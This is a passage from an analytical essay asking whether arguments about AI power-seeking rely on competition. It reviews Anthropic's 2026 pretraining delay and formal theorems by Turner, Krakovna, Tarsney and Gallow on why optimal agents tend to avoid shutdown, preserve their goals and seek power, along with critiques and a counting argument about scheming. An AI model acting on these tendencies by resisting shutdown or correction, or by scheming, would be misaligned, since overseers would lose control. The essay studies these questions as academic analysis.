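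People also may not keep doing the breeding for long. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Boudry and Friederich argue that machines that redesign themselves would choose their successors with foresight, so selection still wouldn't be blind. They are probably right, but they found domestication reassuring because people were choosing, and an AI with foresight would breed for whatever it valued.

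### Six weeks in a race

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. The statement says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Four months later, Anthropic did slow down, at least a little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving later ones. According to Rojas (2026),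 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when one might expect strong pressure from investors. The delay therefore counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice at all.

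The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. If the company kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

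These figures measure capabilities, so they don't show how many customers or how much of its lead Anthropic might lose. They do suggest that the company found a visible form of restraint that may improve safety but barely slows the technology, which is roughly what one would expect if competition left it fairly little room to slow down. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and reached a natural break.

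Hendrycks also allows for careful companies, but predicts that less careful ones will overtake them. Nobody could observe that within days of the announcement. Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had described Anthropic in September as winning the race, and a company in third place might have less room to wait.

Another reader of the LessWrong post used made-up numbers to explain why a worried company might keep going. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if your company builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If you stop and the competitor carries on, the chance falls by 20 percentage points. Without the competitor, stopping to do more safety work would not cause that drop. Amodei (2026) reasons similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting a full pause partly because "we must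 not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also gives two reasons that don't involve a rival, namely that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely.

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety too. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best if Anthropic leads. His example supports Boudry and Friederich's point that the effects of competition depend on what it rewards. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races ahead to pull others towards safety also gives them a reason to race towards superintelligence.

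### An argument that needs its rivals

Most of the arguments in this part of the debate fail the test of removing every rival, by design. If there were only one developer and no hostile state, Hendrycks's argument would have no market to reward the bold agent, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would lose most of the pressure to hand decisions to machines. That would be a flaw if the arguments were about a lone AI. But they describe a world in which several companies are months apart in AI development and governments worry about one another, and their main premise is true in that world.

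Because these arguments depend on rivals, they can't show that intelligence or having a goal leads to power-seeking by itself. A binding agreement to slow down would also weaken them more than it would weaken Bostrom's argument. Lifland accordingly wants an immediate pause and then an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

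Critics of capitalism are likely to agree with much of this. In Blix and Glimmer's example, shareholders replace an oil executive who refuses to drill. Hendrycks's cautious developer is in the same position. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, quotes Amodei's remark that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and answers, "Yes, absolutely." But he disagrees with Amodei about who should set the pace, because he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself.

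The disagreement with Chiang is deeper, because he treats the resemblance between AI and ruthless companies as a sign that people are imagining the danger, whereas Hendrycks thinks such companies are among the things that would produce it. Hendrycks also blames more than capitalism. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, although only one had a capitalist economy, and two socialist states could race to build military AI. Even public ownership of AI under a single world government would leave the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise about taxes, because a state that could fund itself from the output of its machines would still need its citizens less.

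## Do the power-seeking theorems need a rival?

Hendrycks includes competition among his premises, as do Kulveit and colleagues, so a reader can see where it enters. Informal arguments about a lone AI are harder to check, because a word like "resources" or "control" could bring in an unstated assumption about rivals. A proof is easier to check because its authors have to list their assumptions, and a reader can look through the list for a competitor.

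Turner and colleagues wrote such a proof partly to answer the charge that people are reading human traits into machines. In their paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, they cite LeCun and Zador's article and the Facebook debate that followed it for this view, and contrast it with the predictions of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell. They conclude that power-seeking comes from "certain graphical symmetries" in the agent's environment. According to Thorstad, most later theorems build on their model.

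### Measuring power

The model is a Markov decision process, like the rover's. Turner and colleagues fix the states, the actions and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving between states, but leave the reward function open. They then ask how well an agent could do from each state, on average, over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount rate, and R(s) is the reward that a reward function R assigns to s. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from s. E is an average over reward functions that the modeller draws from some probability distribution.

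The rest of the formula corrects two faults in a plain average of V*. The agent is already in s and can't affect the reward there, so the formula subtracts R(s). The discounted weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula divides by that sum. The result is the average reward per future step for an agent that always chooses perfectly.

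In the paper's small example, an agent starts by choosing whether to switch itself off for good, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. On the right, the agent can stay in either the lower or the upper state and move freely between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to go straight back down.

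Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off receives the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. The lower left state falls in between:

| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
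|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Stay off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Stay, or alternate with the upper left state | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Lower right | Stay, or move to the upper right state and stay there | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The left-hand value follows from the fact that the agent cannot stay upstairs. On its first step it can take the better of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the better one is upstairs, it has to come back down on the second step, so the second-step reward averages only 1/2 across both cases. The pattern then repeats, which gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

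These values depend on the distribution of reward functions. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that the right-hand room offers more power without relying on one particular distribution.

They also had to show that their conclusion wasn't true by definition. The best policy doesn't always lead towards more POWER, as they show with an example that uses uniform random rewards. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds. The more powerful state is a detour for most goals, as an international airport is for a traveller going to the next village.

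### Swapping the rewards

The central proof pairs up reward functions. It takes one under which the left room is the better choice and swaps the rewards of matching states, so the two entrances exchange rewards, as do the two lower states and the two upper states.

The right room allows everything the left room does. After the swap, the agent can get any rewards on the right that it could get on the left before, so the right room is now worth at least as much as the left room was. Any rewards it can now get on the left were previously available on the right, so the left room is now worth no more than the right room was, and the right room is now the better choice.

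So every reward function that makes left better has a partner that makes right better. No two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original function. The reward functions that make left better therefore can't outnumber those that make right better.

Right can also be better under both reward functions in a pair. Suppose the upper right state has a reward of 1, the upper left state has 0.9 and every other state has 0. An agent that cares about the long run can average 1 per step on the right but only 0.45 on the left, because it can be in the upper left state only half the time. If the two rewards are swapped, it can average 0.9 on the right and 0.5 on the left, so right is still better.

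This gives Turner and colleagues their definition of "most". They take any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements make left optimal and how many make right optimal. With eight states and eight different rewards, there are 40,320 arrangements. An action tends to be optimal if its count is at least as high as the other's for every starting reward function. They compare the POWER of two states in the same way, across rearranged distributions.

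"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a tie is enough. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, there are eight arrangements. Three make left better, three make right better, and two make neither better because the reward is in the off state or at the start. Turner and colleagues prove separately that for some reward functions more arrangements favor right than left, and that there is no reward function for which more favor left.

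With uniform random rewards and an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, going right is best about 47% of the time, going left 29% and switching off 24%. Going right is therefore best more often than either alternative, but for less than half of all goals. These figures depend on treating every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, which critics dispute.

### Why the agent avoids shutdown

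Turner and colleagues prove their result about the two rooms for every discount rate, but it requires one set of possible futures to contain a close, step-by-step copy of another. Few realistic environments are so regular. Their result about shutdown requires less symmetry, but it applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future (γ = 1), so only where the agent ends up matters, not what happens along the way.

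If the agent could stay forever in any of at least three states, it tends to end up somewhere other than any given one of them, in the same voting sense of "tends". For example, a robot that could park anywhere in a room will probably not finish in the exact centre.

The robot might still drive across the centre because it can leave again, but a permanent off state has no exit, so the robot must avoid that state to finish anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

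That sentence goes a little beyond the small example, where the agent switches itself off and nobody else is present. To represent people who can switch the agent off, a modeller has to write their behaviour into the dynamics, as Russell did for the coffee robot's owner. The theorem applies if one action leads to people switching the agent off, or equally to the agent falling off a cliff, while another action keeps many futures available.

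### Looking for a competitor in the premises

The theorems rest on these premises:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can always tell which state it is in.
- The dynamics are fixed. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, though chance may play a part.
- Rewards depend on the state, and the agent maximises their discounted total or long-run average.
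- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- One set of options contains a copy of another, which makes the swap possible.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.
- For the shutdown result, the off state is permanent and the agent could settle in other states instead.

The environment has no second player, only a set of states, one agent's actions and a rule for what happens next. It has no prices, because nobody buys or sells anything, and no limited stock for others to use up. The agent faces Robinson Crusoe's kind of scarcity, because it can be in only one state at a time and has to give up one future to have another. Its choices therefore matter, but nobody else gains what it gives up.

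The Pac-Man example comes closest to including an opponent. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the video game but discard its usual scoring, so that the reward function can be anything. In one position, a ghost kills Pac-Man if it goes left. If it goes another way, it can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes, so staying alive is best under most rearrangements of the rewards.

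In the model, the ghosts have no goals, though a player may think of them as enemies. They are part of the rule that takes the game from one screen to the next. If we replace the ghost on the left with a pit, the same screens remain available in the other directions and the proof is unchanged.

Fixed dynamics can represent only some opponents. They can describe a ghost that always moves towards Pac-Man's present position, but not one that works out what kind of player it faces and changes its strategy accordingly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted on distinguishing other people, who adapt their strategies in this way, from the weather. These theorems treat any opponent as part of the environment, like the weather.

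The paper's remarks about money and turnpike theory are also not part of its proofs. Turnpike theory is only one of its comparisons, along with animals that evolved flight independently and computer vision networks that all learn to detect edges.

One of the paper's appendices shows that an agent can gain power by learning, without taking anything from anyone. Optimal policies can assume unrealistic knowledge. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you can't win the lottery at will. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to what an agent knows how to do. In their example, the environment stays the same throughout, and an agent could end up in any of five states, two of which are almost impossible to find. With uniform random rewards, its power is 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the states and 5/6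 once it can reach all five.

Competition is easier to find in the prose that Turner later wrote around the theorems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, opens with two imagined disasters. In the first, small firms build AI systems that compete for customers' money and attention as intensely as Facebook does, until people lose control of the future. Turner also warns that badly specified AIs will take resources from people because "there are only so many resources to go around". A critic could fairly quote these passages as market imagery, but they describe possible consequences of building such systems, and the proofs don't use them. In the original paper, the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture.

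### Doors that lock behind the agent

The result in this example holds without a rival because the agent can't return once it has entered a room or switched itself off. If it could always go back, switching off first would take some time but wouldn't remove any of its options.

Turner proves this for agents that care about the distant future as much as the present. If the agent can get from any state to any other, POWER at γ = 1 is the same in every state. More generally, if the agent can get from one state to another with certainty, the second state has at most as much POWER as the first. In a deterministic environment, it has less only if the move puts some worthwhile long-run outcome out of reach.

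We can apply this to the two rooms by adding a door from each room back to the start and a timer that wakes the agent after it switches off. The agent can now reach any state from any other. At γ = 1, all eight states have the same POWER, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no reason to avoid being off for a while.

With a lower discount rate, delays still matter, but often only slightly. Turner and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

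Restarting a machine takes longer than one step, so suppose people have a 10% chance of restarting it at each step. At γ = 0.99, about 91% of the agent's discounted future then comes after the restart, whereas a permanent shutdown leaves none. The agent therefore has much less to gain from resisting a pause than from resisting a permanent shutdown, though it still has something to gain.

This holds only if the machine has the same goal when it is switched back on. Engineers often switch a machine off to change it, and giving it a new goal could permanently prevent it from achieving the old one. The theorems assume a fixed reward function, so they don't cover this case.

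Irreversible changes can happen with or without a rival. A second rover could permanently occupy the only ice field, or a landslide could bury it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can't restore it afterwards but can still break it later if it waits. Here too the robot is keeping its options open, in a way most owners would welcome.

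### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies or have a complete view of their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards its designers supply, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

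They return to Pac-Man and simplify the game to three final outcomes, in which Pac-Man dies, eats an apple or eats a cherry. Suppose these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders and survival is best in four, the same count as for the rover.

From any order that ranks death best, we can make survival best in two ways, by swapping death's utility with the apple's or with the cherry's. This leads to the general theorem. Suppose that every setting that makes a procedure choose from set A can be changed in n ways to make it choose from set B, and that these changes never produce the same new setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings make the procedure choose from B as from A.

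The earlier paper by Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli show that it does, provided the swaps lead to different settings.

Many procedures qualify, including some that are not intelligent. One ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so Pac-Man survives two times in three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no setting can redirect it. The condition is very general because it requires neither a competitor nor a plan, but a procedure that keeps its options open by luck is very different from the strategic planner that Carlsmith describes.

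The result also depends on what the settings control. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the settings assign a value to each first move and the procedure picks the highest, the player dies under four out of five rearrangements of those values. If they assign values to final outcomes, most lead the player to go down and survive. The same style of counting can therefore predict self-preservation or self-destruction. Turner and Tadepalli think settings that control only actions are less worrying but also less useful, since people usually want to tell a machine what to achieve.

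The game also illustrates why Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow with ability. After 1,000 steps, a player that has left the first room could be looking at any of far more screens than one that has stayed. A procedure that picks the final screen with the highest reward will therefore leave the room for most choices of reward. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever its designers reward. It isn't retargetable in this respect, whereas a later algorithm, Go-Explore, probably is. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

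The theorems add no competitor. The game's deadly traps are part of the environment, as the ghosts are. The paper mentions AI "competing with humanity for control over the future", but as a feared outcome rather than an assumption.

Turner later criticized the earlier approach. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the first theorems, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects to its unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training, not to any hidden rival, and says the work on retargetability treats rewards more realistically.

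### Goals that come out of training

Developers train an AI until it behaves well on the tasks they set. This rules out many goals, so the AI's goals aren't a random draw from all conceivable ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the result still holds among the goals that remain.

They illustrate the problem with CoinRun, a game in which an agent learns to reach a coin at the end of each level. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" would produce the same behaviour in training, so training left both possible. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end because it had learned the wrong goal.

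Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal at random from the training-compatible set, the goals that fit its behaviour in training. They put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or go on to other states, some of which it can visit repeatedly.

Training never reached these states, so their rewards can change without affecting how the agent behaved in training. Suppose a training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a new goal that fits the training equally well, but under which the agent does better by staying on. If there are n suitable states, there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that settle the choice lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three-quarters for three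 states and 99% for 99.

The number of suitable states depends on the discount rate. A state is suitable if the agent can expect its discounted visits there to add up to more than one. Suppose the agent would arrive on its tenth step and then stay. Its discounted visits would add up to about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, which makes the state suitable, but only about 0.004 at γ = 0.5, which doesn't. More patient agents therefore have more reasons to stay on.

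The assumption that an agent receives the reward for shutting down only once matters more than it first appears to. In the original model, an agent that is off keeps receiving that state's reward forever. Suppose the agent could instead reach any of three other states in one step and stay there. At γ = 0.9, staying in a state is worth ten visits to it, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every alternative. If the rewards are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for one goal in 4,000, far below the one in four that the theorem allows. If the shutdown reward also repeated, shutdown would be best for exactly one goal in four. The assumption therefore makes shutdown look much rarer, but it doesn't involve anyone who competes with the agent.

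Krakovna and Kramar's other stated assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, the states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the discount rate is high, and the new situation is very different from training. None of these requires a rival. Training among rivals doesn't change n either, because n depends only on the states the agent can reach afterwards. An agent trained in a game of conquest and an agent trained alone in a maze would get the same fraction if they faced the same new situation. The theorem is therefore independent of competition, but it also can't account for any rivalrous habits an agent might learn in training.

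### A theorem with resources and a theorem without

Tarsney describes an earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016), that does include resources. An agent divides them among separate regions of its environment, and its allocation at one step produces new resources for the next. Because resources are a premise, this theorem offers more support for a suspicion of economic thinking than Turner and colleagues' model does. But an agent can invest resources over time without a competitor, as Robinson Crusoe does when he saves grain for planting.

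Tarsney's own version models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one final outcome. It drops the resources and the stream of rewards, and the agent may value the possible outcomes in any way. Other people could appear in the tree only as chance events with fixed probabilities, so the model doesn't need a competitor. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by treating every way of swapping utilities between outcomes as equally likely, much as Turner and colleagues do with rewards.

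Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that the claim can predict only so much. We can't rank many pairs of options by power without knowing something about what the agent wants. For example, one option might lead to a choice between two outcomes and another to a gamble over several others, with neither clearly giving more control. The ranking is more informative when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well under almost any goal.

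## What the theorems assume in place of competition

The power-seeking theorems don't assume that an AI has rivals, but they could still be a poor guide to real AI systems. Several philosophers and AI researchers, now including Turner, accept the proofs but doubt that much about real systems follows from them. They question whether keeping options open leads to disempowering people, and whether what most possible goals favour predicts what one trained system will do.

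### Staying on and taking over

Thorstad objects first that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs the disempowerment claim. Resistance to shutdown normally enters that argument later, in reply to the hope that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take control. The theorems suggest why switching it off could fail, but not why the AI would want control in the first place.

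Turner and colleagues did conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take everything it could, partly to stop people from closing them. But an agent can value open options, as most people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the agents in the theorems seek POWER, which sounds like what a takeover requires. But POWER only measures how well an agent could achieve its own goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

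A defender can rightly answer that if people hold the switch, an AI that resists shutdown has already taken some control from them. Russell had this worry about the robot with the force field. But losing some control is much less than humanity permanently losing control of its future. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they caution that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

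The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think that convergence may not push AI "all of the way to the destruction of humanity". They compare AI to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate their competitors, since a state may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the threat of retaliation also restrains states.

### A hundred states for counting sheep

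For the next objection, Thorstad replaces the single off state in the two-room environment with a region called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can stay in its current state or move to any other Dreamland state in one step, but it can never leave. It can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

The theorems favour regions that offer more options, so they favour Dreamland if it is large enough. Thorstad gives no figures, but we can calculate them for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, when every state has a uniform random reward:

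| States in the region | Region is best | Right room is best | Left room is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original off state) | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Most goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown if there is only one off state, but nearly all goals lead it into Dreamland if Dreamland has a hundred states in which the agent counts sheep. An agent in Dreamland is about as harmless as one that is off.

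Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by telling their AI systems about it. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

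Defenders might reply that the real world is much bigger than two rooms. If an agent could settle in any of 10,000 states outside, a hundred-state Dreamland would be best for only about 1% of goals. But Dreamland is easy to enlarge. A counter with forty binary digits has more than a trillion states, and nobody expects an AI to give up its work for a longer counter.

An AI would probably care about some differences between states and ignore others. People build machines to fetch coffee or prove theorems, so the machines' goals will probably distinguish between states of the outside world more than between readings on a counter. This restores the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown, but the argument now depends on a claim about the goals people give to machines as well as on the symmetry of the environment.

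### Goals an agent does not have

Thorstad's third objection is about swapping rewards. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 to each of two states in the left room and 1 to each of two states in the right room. It will switch itself off. Swapping the values of the off state and the upper right state gives a goal that favours going right. But that isn't the agent's goal, so the agent will still switch itself off.

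The theorems might instead mean that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training would have given it one of the swapped goals. Thorstad doubts this too, and gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would easily have swapped the two values. Adding blackmail and murder as options doesn't make Thorstad more dangerous either. Some crime is now the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values, but that doesn't give Thorstad a three in four chance of becoming a criminal.

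Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is only a partial answer, because it swaps only the rewards of states that training never reached. The example of the old lady is a poor comparison for such cases, because nearly everyone is brought up not to rob people. A better comparison would be a person facing a kind of temptation that nobody had faced before.

But people carry moral lessons into new situations, and Thorstad expects capable AI systems to do so as well. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because it wants to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider this plan. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that lessons carry over, but it only shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, not which goals would guide a system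 acting on its own.

An earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), also objects that the theorems leave out the designers. Treating all reward functions alike shows what might happen if nobody used judgement in choosing one. Defenders have examples of judgement going wrong, such as when researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen, but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none is nearly bad enough to suggest a catastrophe.

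### What random desires favour

Thorstad argues that an AI's goals won't be random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes they are random and asks how much follows from that. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible outcome a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value. Each outcome includes Sia's own actions, so Sia might prefer one route to a result over another.

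If Sia has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the options are. If Sia has more options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low, whereas a certain outcome can easily be either. Certain outcomes are therefore the best option more often, and also the worst. For desires that follow a bell curve, Gallow measures this by squaring the probabilities of an act's outcomes, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two. In one illustration with three acts, this bias changes the chances from a third each to 38%, 33% and 29%. It can never rule an act out. Gallow proves that if there are n acts, Sia chooses any given one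 with a probability of at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Changing them leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets it pick the better of two. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn in the same way, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

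Finally, Sia prefers choices that lead to more choices. Each day in Gallow's example, Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes, Sia takes the first only if it wants that prize more than any of the other four, which happens one time in five.

These results confirm one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's final goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better reasoning. Even a bias towards having more choices can endanger Sia. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia picks a plan at random and sticks to it, it will probably play.

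For similar reasons, Gallow doubts that a bias towards open options favours getting rid of people. People might switch Sia off, which would end its choices. But other agents give Sia decisions to make, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. An attack would also leave a lot to chance, because its outcome would depend on how people responded. Gallow adds that a bias can make something more likely without making it likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

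One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that the even odds between two plans are irrelevant. Suppose nine of Sia's ten plans start with building better technology. Either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten starts with technology. Gallow's game with the prizes works the same way. The disagreement is therefore about whether resources and technology make many more plans possible in practice. They usually would for a machine that needs energy to do anything.

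Gallow's conclusion also depends on letting Sia care about every detail of how it gets what it wants. A Sia with random desires is as likely to hate gathering resources as to enjoy it. Developers mostly want AI systems that care about results, and such a system would have fewer reasons to refuse useful resources. Gallow may therefore underestimate how much the goals that people actually try to build would converge. This is again a question about development, and Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems will want.

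### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems and tries to assume as little as possible. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. He treats every rearrangement of its utilities as equally likely, and otherwise assumes only that no range of utilities is impossible and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney also defines two kinds of convergence that are weaker than the absolute kind, which requires certainty. Given two options, an aim is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that better serves the aim as to choose the other, and strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the better-serving option.

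To define power, he uses lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other option, and more | More than half the time |
| All the lotteries of the other option, with room to shift some probability from any outcome to any other | Always |
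| The same as the first row, after swapping some outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same as the second row, after swapping some outcomes | More than half the time |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy or computing power might fit the second row if they improve an agent's chances of success at anything it tries. Tarsney admits this is an idealisation, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

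Four outcomes are enough to illustrate Tarsney's proof that power can't always rank such choices. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 by boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 by boosting the good one. So the two agents want different kinds of power. To predict which option an AI will choose, we need to know which kind of agent its developers are likely to produce.

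Both agents could make good use of near-absolute power, so the prediction is firmer when such power is available, but it still depends on what each agent can get without it. Suppose a bid for power fails one time in ten, leaving the agent with 0, and otherwise lets it bring about any outcome with 99% probability. The hard-to-please agent expects about 0.89 from the bid and at most 1/2 without it, so it makes the attempt. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1 without the bid, so it does not make the attempt.

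Tarsney thinks convergence would be much less useful for predicting what AI systems do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky. Rivals weaken the prediction in this case, though we would expect them to strengthen it if the argument depended on competition.

Tarsney also answers Gallow's point that a bias doesn't make something likely. An even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power, he writes, "would be more than enough to worry about". He is right about the stakes, but we would need evidence about real systems to establish an even chance. He doesn't argue that their goals will be close to random, and he allows that developers may learn to give them goals that make power unattractive or harmless.

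### Counting goals and counting sums

Inferring how likely something is from how many goals favour it is called a counting argument. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Critics reply that training may give us a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith had suggested that many different goals could make an AI scheme, but only fairly specific goals would make it behave well without scheming. On this argument, other things equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer than an AI that behaves well without scheming.

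Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples, and it learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Almost all the ways of assigning sums to pairs that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers for nearly every other pair. Based on that count, we would expect the network to have learned nothing useful about addition.

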